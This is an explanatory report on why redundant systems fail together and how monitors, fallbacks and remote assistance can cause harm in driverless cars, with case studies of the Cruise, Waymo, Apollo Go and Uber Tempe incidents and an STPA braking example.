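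Diversity can make a majority-voting system fail more often than its individual programs. For example, program A might fail in fog and snow, B in snow and glare, and C in glare and fog. Each program fails in two conditions, but the majority is wrong in all three. If the conditions are equally rare and never coincide, the voted system fails 1.5 times as often as any one program.

Knight and Leveson published the classic experimental test in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program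 that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The study's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison has limited precision. Others had forgotten one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may more easily catch mistakes peculiar to one person, leaving those that many people make. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences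 in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three versions, with voting, failed on 0.004%, roughly 18 times less often. The published failure counts imply that, if the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, more than 30 times less often again. These figures are averages, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

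The result started a bitter argument. Algirdas Avižienis, lead author of the taxonomy of faults and failures, and several of his former students objected that the experiment wasn't really N-version programming, because the programmers were students in a class who did little testing and had no documented rules for keeping their work isolated. In the objectors' own study, six teams each used a different language, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

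Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier studies, and that they had isolated the programmers in the same way. They also pointed out that the study with six languages had used a 64-page specification with so much design detail that the programs were practically identical. The reply is one side's account, but its main point is convincing. Counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail on the same inputs, and in the 27 programs even faults in unrelated parts of the code caused coincident failures. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are very different from industrial systems, which limits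 all of these experiments.

Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, though their certification didn't rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that expose mistakes in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, each company used more than one type of processor in its redundant computers.

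### Learned models that make the same mistakes

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. The versions are useful only if the models that write them make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

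| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. Models that shared neither still agreed roughly 40% of the time, so buying from different suppliers removes only a small part of the problem. Suppliers' names can also be a poor guide to whether models fail independently. Two models on the Helm leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

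More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. The rain example suggests how this can happen. If engineers eliminate every miss outside heavy rain, the average miss probabilities of the detector and the radar fall by half, to 0.0005 and 0.005. Assuming independence, the joint miss probability would now be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, but it is still 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 100 instead of 25. Improving the channels on easy cases leaves mostly failures with a shared cause.

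These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Agreement matters when a voter combines the models' answers, because different wrong answers don't form a majority. Pedestrian detectors that miss someone all give the same wrong answer, "nobody there", so only the frequency of joint errors matters for them.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a measure that covers both. They tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks and scored each pair for shared wrong answers, with zero as the level expected by chance. They also estimated how different the models are by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions, since texts that compress well together have patterns in common. The average score fell from 0.167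 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so correlated failure was roughly halved but still above chance. Similarity in the answers' meaning was a much poorer predictor. Greater diversity went with less correlated failure in all ten families, though the association was clearly distinguishable from zero in only four.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows what correlation does to a vote.

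In this 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best and the weaker ones vote too. Still, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on 99.6% of questions.

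None of these rates applies to networks that process camera images, but the mechanism does. If two companies train their networks on street scenes with few pedestrians at dusk, both networks will have difficulty at dusk, whatever their architectures. Training them on separately collected data addresses this cause more directly than changing the number of layers does.

### The case for multiplying sensor channels

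Developers who give a car separate camera and radar channels have a good physical argument for multiplying their failure rates. A camera depends on light from the scene, while a radar sends out its own radio waves. A dark coat at dusk can make a pedestrian hard for the camera to detect, but it hardly affects the radar. A metal barrier's radar echo can drown out a pedestrian's without affecting the camera. Hardware faults such as a cracked lens and a broken antenna are also unrelated.

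Multiplying the channels' miss rates would also reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that a car overlooks at most one pedestrian in 100 million, testers need about 300 million encounters without a miss. If two independent channels may each miss one in 10,000, testers need only about 30,000 encounters per channel without a miss.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that different sensing principles reduce the correlation between physical failures, but not that this makes design faults in the processing independent. They ask for positive evidence of low correlation. Learned channels can lose independence after the sensors in several ways. If developers label the radar's training data with the help of camera images, people who don't show up in the images will be missing from the radar's examples too. If the same engineers assemble both data sets, they may forget wheelchair users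 in both. A parked van can also hide a pedestrian from both sensors at once.

The most direct evidence of whether two channels fail together is a count of the encounters in which both miss, which requires a third source of truth, such as human labels or staged tests. Comparing the two channels' records isn't enough, because when both miss a pedestrian, both records show an empty street. Knight and Leveson criticised the same shortcut in software testing, where some engineers assumed that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed.

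Testers can start by checking how often the radar misses the pedestrians that the detector missed. If the two fail independently, the radar misses 1 in 100 of them. In the rain example it misses 1 in 4, so even 100 such cases would usually expose the problem. Confirming independence takes more cases, because the radar has to find all of about 300 pedestrians that the detector missed before testers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of them. Collecting 300 detector misses takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing the pair directly against a limit of 10⁻⁵.

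The saving therefore disappears once someone has to prove the assumption behind it. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the failure rates required of life-critical systems, experiments can't justify the assumption that the programs fail independently, and subjective arguments aren't strong enough to replace the experiments.

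Developers can make a more modest claim if they measure both channels in each difficult condition, assume both fail where data are scarce, and multiply their failure probabilities only within conditions where joint tests have found little dependence. In the rain example, that would mean accepting a penalty factor of at least 25. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) list diversity of function, physics, design and data among the principles for safe architectures. Under existing aviation guidance, a backup can have a lower assurance level than the primary channel if the applicant shows sufficient independence. Fenn and colleagues suggest that these levels could be reversed when the primary channel is learned, so that the backup has to meet the strictest requirements.

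### One software version on every vehicle

Cars in a fleet are also copies of one another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, each of which gets stuck on one day in 1,000 on average. If the cars get stuck independently, staff have to retrieve about one a day, and ten or more would get stuck on the same day about once in nine million days. Now suppose the cars get stuck only in a situation that occurs on one day in 1,000 and affects them all. The average is still one car per day, but all 1,000 get stuck at once. The failure rate per car or per kilometre is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether stuck cars will block the streets.

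Copies of the same software don't always fail together, because they may receive different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of computers that ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software, in which the second copy survived 82% of the software-caused failures. Likewise, a dazzling reflection in one street stops only the cars that drive past it. The dangerous situations affect many cars at once, such as a power cut that darkens the traffic lights, the first snow of the winter or a faulty map update. San Francisco and Wuhan have each already had large numbers of robotaxis stop at the same time.

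Running different software on parts of the fleet would help only to the extent that the versions fail differently. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement may not all be shared error, but using a variety of models did not make the decisions independent.

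Engineers also have to test and maintain a second version, and if it is worse than the first, the fleet will have more failures on average. An easier precaution is to release each update to a small group of cars first. This catches mistakes that appear within days, but not a weakness that appears only in snow.

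## Monitors, fallbacks and remote help as sources of failure

Engineers can add a *monitor* instead of a second channel that does the same job as the first. A monitor is a simpler component that watches the first channel and blocks or replaces its output when a check fails. Control then passes to a *fallback*, which in a car is often a rule to brake and stop. A monitor can prevent a lot of harm, but it can also stop a car that was driving well, and a car stopped in a traffic lane is dangerous too.

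### A simple component that guards a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on critical systems. It has a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them. Car engineers also use the terms "doer" and "checker", and aviation engineers use the term *runtime assurance*.

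*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only needs a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to do everything the complex controller can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, which gets it away from the terrain but couldn't be used to fly a whole mission.

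In principle, adding a monitor and a fallback moves the burden of proof from the network to the parts around it. One approach therefore requires thorough verification of the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. Another assumes nothing about the fallback, so something has to check each time that the fallback's next action would be safe.

Fenn and colleagues find the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, but doubt that it applies to learned components. If the monitor, switch and fallback need level A, the strictest assurance level, current practice sets three conditions. The learned component must still reach at least level C, the monitor must detect all of the learned component's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned component may disable the monitor. Engineers can probably meet the third condition by isolating the monitor,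 but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether engineers can meet the first two.

Fenn and colleagues point out that designers who let a monitor simply disconnect a component assume that losing the component's function is less serious than the component performing it incorrectly. That is often true of a car's planner, since the car can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a working controller.

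Designers also have to decide how the fallback ends. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback stays in control permanently. A car built that way would need a person to retrieve it after every false alarm. Their version, which they applied to a small rover and an artificial pancreas, can return control to the neural network and retrain it while the system runs. Returning control makes false alarms less disruptive, but the decision to return it can also be wrong.

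### Missed failures and false alarms

A monitored system can do harm because the monitor misses a failure, or because it raises a false alarm and the fallback does harm. The rate of harmful events is roughly

h = f × (1 − c) + a × q

Here f is the rate at which the component produces dangerous outputs, and c is the share of them that the monitor catches in time. The false alarm rate is a, and q is the probability that the fallback does harm. (A fallback can also do harm after a correct alarm, but that adds very little when false alarms are much more common than correct ones.)

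Suppose a car's driving software produces one dangerous output per 1,000 hours, and each one does harm unless the monitor catches it. Suppose also that one in 10,000 sudden stops does harm. The next table uses invented numbers to compare three settings of the same monitor.

| Setting | Dangerous outputs caught | False alarms per hour | Harm from missed failures, per hour | Harm from needless stops, per hour | Total |
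|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The strict monitor catches the most failures, but the car is five times as dangerous with it as with the medium one. The best setting depends on the road. On a motorway, one sudden stop in 100 might do harm. At that rate, the strict monitor causes a harmful stop every 100 hours, and the car would be ten times safer with no monitor.

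The table also assumes that the monitor is equally good in all conditions. Suppose instead that it misses half of all dangerous outputs in fog and 0.5% of them otherwise. Fog makes up 1% of driving time, but half of the dangerous outputs occur in it, because fog affects the driving software too. Testers who inject faults at random moments will measure an average miss rate of 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1%, the same as for the medium setting. On the road, the monitor misses

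0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005 ≈ 25%

of the dangerous outputs. With the same false alarms as before, the total rises to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 13 times the figure for the medium setting. To measure c properly, testers have to inject faults in the conditions in which the component really fails.

### What information a monitor needs

To check an output against its input, a monitor needs some information about what the right output would have been. It can recompute the pressure for a brake controller, but to check a pedestrian detector it would have to find the pedestrians itself. The monitor could check only the outputs, but then it is hard to define a safe output without knowing the input, as Fenn and colleagues note.

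Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they need the same kind of assurance as the component they guard. Inputs that look familiar but that the component gets wrong are even harder to catch, because nobody knows in advance what they look like.

Even a monitor with a simple rule needs good measurements. At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to stop once it starts braking. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, the car can travel up to 4.5 m before braking starts, so the monitor must act when an obstacle is still 23.25 m away. On a wet road, where the car can brake only half as hard, that distance grows to 42 m.

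The monitor therefore needs an estimate of how slippery the road is. If a learned component produces this estimate, a designer can replace any uncertain value with the worst case. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would be safe in this respect, but would step in at 42 m even when the planner was about to brake comfortably. Some designers propose adapting the margin to how risky the situation is. Fenn and colleagues object that recognising the situation also requires perception, so the safeguard would depend on the function it is meant to protect.

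This circularity is worst when the monitor uses the component's own results. Suppose it checks whether the planned path hits anything on the detector's list of objects. If the detector has missed the pedestrian, she isn't on the list, and the monitor approves a dangerous path. The check can still catch planner mistakes, but its c is zero for the failure that dominated the car's fault tree, even if the monitor's code has been proved correct.

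Less obvious sharing can have the same effect. If the monitor receives images after other software has resized them and adjusted their colours, a mistake in that software affects both the network and the monitor. Fenn and colleagues conclude that either the monitor must receive the raw input or the image-processing software must have the same assurance as the monitor.

An independent sensor avoids some of this. A simple check on lidar or radar data could make the car brake for any solid object in its path, but it would also produce false alarms for blowing rubbish and clouds of steam. Supporters of another design, *model-centred assurance*, argue that the main system's perception will always have more resources than the monitor's, so the monitor should use the same inputs. They may be right about average accuracy, but c depends on how accurate the monitor is when the main system fails.

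### Cruise in San Francisco: a pull-over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote an accompanying technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from both reports.

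The Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car's software had predicted she would leave its lane in time, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane. The Nissan then hit her at about 35 km/h and knocked her into the Cruise car's path.

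| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian cross, but the software doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's tracker drops her, and later detections are intermittent |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
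| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode that slows the car down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m |

According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The fallback caused what happened after the first stop, when the car was attempting to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the definition doesn't require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible.

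The fallback depended on perception when perception was least reliable. The collision software had classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped the side of yours. The software relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

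Two cruder checks worked better. The car braked before the impact because it detected something in the road ahead, even though the tracker had lost the pedestrian. It stopped again because its wheel was slipping, which the software could measure without cameras or lidar. Without this second stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the fallback had a functional insufficiency, as the detector did. Koopman warns that parts of the reports are redacted and recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. That assumption, if anything, makes the unfavorable facts in them more credible.

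Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had begun to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their confirmation, which *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists among the measures that could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to keep cars out of the way. In August 2023, a line of stationary Cruise cars had clogged streets in the city's North Beach district and drawn bad publicity.

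The remote staff, who were contractors, saw and heard the collision but described it as minor, so Cruise first rated it that way. More than six hours passed before an internal message stated clearly that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it. Cruise then failed to volunteer information about the dragging to regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles.

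### How many people a fleet needs on call

Waiting for a person is a good rule if a person is available. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends six questions an hour to remote staff, who need one minute per question. That makes 6,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 100 people busy without a break. If each car sends only one question every ten hours, the work falls to 100 minutes an hour, and two people can keep up.

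But two people can barely keep up with the questions. If questions arrive at random and the time to answer each one follows an exponential distribution, a car waits more than two minutes on average for someone to become free. Adding a third person cuts the average wait to about 13 seconds.

Now suppose the company employs ten people, five times the minimum, and a power cut raises each car's rate from one question in ten hours to six an hour. At first, 100 questions arrive each minute and the staff answer ten. If each car drives for ten minutes between an answer and its next question, more than half the fleet is stationary within ten minutes. The number of stopped cars eventually levels off at around 900, because waiting cars don't send new questions. Each car then waits about an hour and a half for every ten minutes of driving.

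Staffing the remote team for an average day works well until a single cause makes every car request help at the same time. The team is therefore a single point of failure for the whole fleet, even though none of the cars has failed in this example.

### Waymo in San Francisco: waiting for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first and wait for the reply. Remote staff answer these requests but don't drive the car. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), they can send a signal about the safest action, and the car's software normally proceeds from there.

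Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission in a filing that the trouble began at about 5 pm, when requests began to far exceed their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an answer came. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In its public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, it adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment. The company had kept the rule, which suited a small fleet, as the fleet grew.

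The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that number must refer to stops. Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 of its cars spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats both figures.

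In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. That leaves at most 64 that ended with someone retrieving the car, and SFCTA reports at least 63. Waymo says the total includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, so the 96% shouldn't be treated as false alarms, and the count doesn't show how many cars were waiting for remote staff.

The city's records are a better source on the harm. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Firefighters had to move a third that was in the way at the burning substation. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy to record many others.

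The first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge Waymo describes, so the queue for confirmations can't explain everything. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended its service, which stopped new trips but didn't clear cars already standing in the road.

A second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders, made the first one worse. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and probably spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but it became overloaded for the same reason the cars were stuck. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the delays on both lines to the surge in requests. It declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, which is needed to repeat the calculation for 1,000 cars.

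Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. So far the state's response has been more limited. The commission's staff asked Waymo for further information, and the company supplied its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to the commission's decision letter (CPUC, 2026).

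### Baidu in Wuhan: more than a hundred cars at once

Starting at 20:57 on 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, some of them in the fast lane, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The Standard relays a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars stopped, and local reports that passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people didn't dare to get out into the traffic. Police reported no injuries and gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause.

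In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gave a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions and emergency buttons that brought no effective help. The article cites no source for any of this. One passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) partly supports it. The person who answered this passenger's emergency call mentioned a network fault, but the answer came within seconds, so at least one button worked.

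The city's transport bureau promised in early April to publish its findings. In late July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily wrote in September that Baidu still hadn't. The only public official finding is therefore the police's preliminary one of "system failure", which could describe two very different events. If the connection failed, the cars could probably still drive, and the rule that made them stop caused the harm. If a bug disabled the driving software, stopping may have been all they could do.

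Regulators acted although no cause of the outage had been published. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that the authorities stopped issuing new licences in April and that three agencies called for self-reviews. An industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually in July. By August, passengers could order Apollo Go cars again in some of Wuhan's suburbs. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a machine-written summary, links the incident to a proposed road safety law that includes duties for makers of autonomous vehicles.

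China has also adopted a mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Work on it began in 2025, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so it isn't simply a reaction to Wuhan. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the industry ministry's summary mentions clear requirements for triggering and carrying out minimal-risk strategies. 凤凰网科技 describes a more specific clause in the June draft, under which a car that loses its connection or its remote help must use its on-board system to find a reasonable course of action.

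### When stopping is a safe state

The probability q that a fallback does harm depends on where the car stops and how long it stays there. Suppose other vehicles hit a stationary car in the fast lane of an expressway once every 50 hours on average (an invented rate). A two-minute stop then has a 0.07% chance of causing a collision, and a two-hour stop has a chance of about 4%. The stop therefore becomes about sixty times as dangerous if remote staff take two hours to respond instead of two minutes. In a parking bay, a two-hour stop would do almost no harm.

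The number of cars that stop together also matters. Drivers can get around one stopped car on most streets, but a hundred stopped cars can block the routes that ambulances and recovery crews need, which makes every stop longer and raises q for each car.

Stopping is a safe state when traffic can get past the car and someone can move it before the wait becomes dangerous. Reaching a place like that usually means driving a little further, and whether the car should do so depends on which of its parts still work. A car that has only lost its cloud connection still has its cameras and planner, so it can leave the expressway by itself and doesn't need to stop in the fast lane.

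After a collision that the software may have misclassified, the car's model of its surroundings may be wrong, so the car should stay where it is until a person has looked at the scene. This rule is practical because collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so the requests for help won't form a long queue. A power cut produces thousands of requests with much the same answer, so staff don't have to answer them one by one. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which lets its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests.

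## Hazards from interaction between parts that meet their specifications

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Accidents like this are a central concern of Nancy Leveson, whose theory of accidents doesn't start from failures. She argues that a system can do something dangerous even when every part does what its designers specified, because nobody made sure that the parts' actions fit together. A fault tree that contains only component failures can't represent such an accident.

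### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A *controller* is anything that gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it, such as a thermostat, a car's planner, a pilot or a company's management. It chooses its commands using a *process model*, its information about the state of the process. Thomas explains in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2013) that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. The Cruise car, for example, pulled over because its software had recorded the wrong kind of collision.

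The matching method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out how each could occur.

### A car with three ways to brake

Suppose a company tests the braking car on public roads with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. The car still has its manufacturer's emergency braking system, which has its own camera and radar.

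The analyst starts with the loss to prevent, here a person's death or injury, and then looks for the hazards that could lead to it. The Finnish research institute VTT (2023) describes a hazard as a state that designers can eliminate or control. By this definition, "the car is too close to a person in its path to stop" is a hazard, but a pedestrian stepping into the road is not. The corresponding safety constraint is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone in its path. Another hazard is that the car brakes so sharply that the vehicle behind can't avoid hitting it.

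Next, the analyst lists who controls what.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Training and rules for the supervisor | Videos from inside the car, incident reports |
| Supervisor | Switches automated driving on or off, brakes, steers | View of the road, alerts from the car |
| Planner | Braking and steering requests | List of objects, speed of the car |
| Factory-fitted system | Emergency braking requests | Its own camera and radar |
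| Brake controller | Pressure commands | Wheel speeds |

Even this simple table shows that both the planner and the factory-fitted system send requests to the brake controller. The analyst has to find out which request takes priority if they differ, a question that didn't come up in the fault tree.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. Every entry must state the circumstances, because they determine whether braking is safe.

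| Kind of unsafe action | Planner | Supervisor | Factory-fitted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Doesn't request braking for a pedestrian in the lane | Doesn't take over while the car drives towards a pedestrian | Doesn't brake because it is off during automated driving |
| Given when harmful | Brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | Takes over during an emergency stop, which cancels the braking | Brakes while the planner is steering round an obstacle |
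| Wrong timing or order | Requests braking after a deliberate pause | Takes over when the car can no longer stop | Sends its request after a weaker one that the controller is already obeying |
| Wrong duration | Stops braking when the pedestrian drops off the list of objects | Releases the pedal as soon as an alert ends | Releases the brakes after a fixed reduction in speed, with the car still moving |

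The last step is to explain how these actions could occur. Suppose the planner's developers, worried about false alarms, specify a one-second pause before any hard braking so that the planner can recheck the detection and the supervisor can act. The supervisor also waits, knowing that the car usually brakes by itself. The company has switched off the factory-fitted system because its requests might conflict with the planner's. A pedestrian comes into view 30 m ahead, and the detector finds her immediately. During the pause, the car travels as far as it would during ten missed images, so it hits her at 6.7 m/s. A supervisor who needs 1.5 s to react can't improve on this, because the planner is already braking by then.

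The detector, planner, brake controller and brakes have all met their specifications. Compared with the fault tree, the analysis has found several new problems:

- The planner delays braking on purpose.
- The factory-fitted system is off exactly when the planner is driving.
- No rule determines which of two braking requests the controller obeys.
- The supervisor gets no alert during the pause.
- Taking over can cancel braking that has already begun.

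An analyst can add any of these to a fault tree after thinking of them, but asking which parts could fail doesn't lead to them. Thomas (2024) similarly argues in *STPA Introduction* that diagrams that break a system down into its functions don't help an analyst find a missing function or one that is unsafe as designed. The missing priority rule for braking requests is an example of the first, and the pause is an example of the second.

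### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the invented scenario above is close to what happened. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system's sensors and computers reported no failures during the trip.

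| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
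| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for her, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It therefore never detected that she was walking across the road, although a few successive positions would have shown it. Uber's engineers also hadn't given the software a way to predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing that way.

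The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber told investigators it had added this pause because of concerns about false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

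Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the pause began. If it had immediately braked as hard as the road allowed, about 9 m/s², and the brakes had taken 0.2 s to respond, it would have hit her at roughly 23 km/h. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 50 to 56 km/h. Removing only the pause would therefore have helped much less than removing the limits as well.

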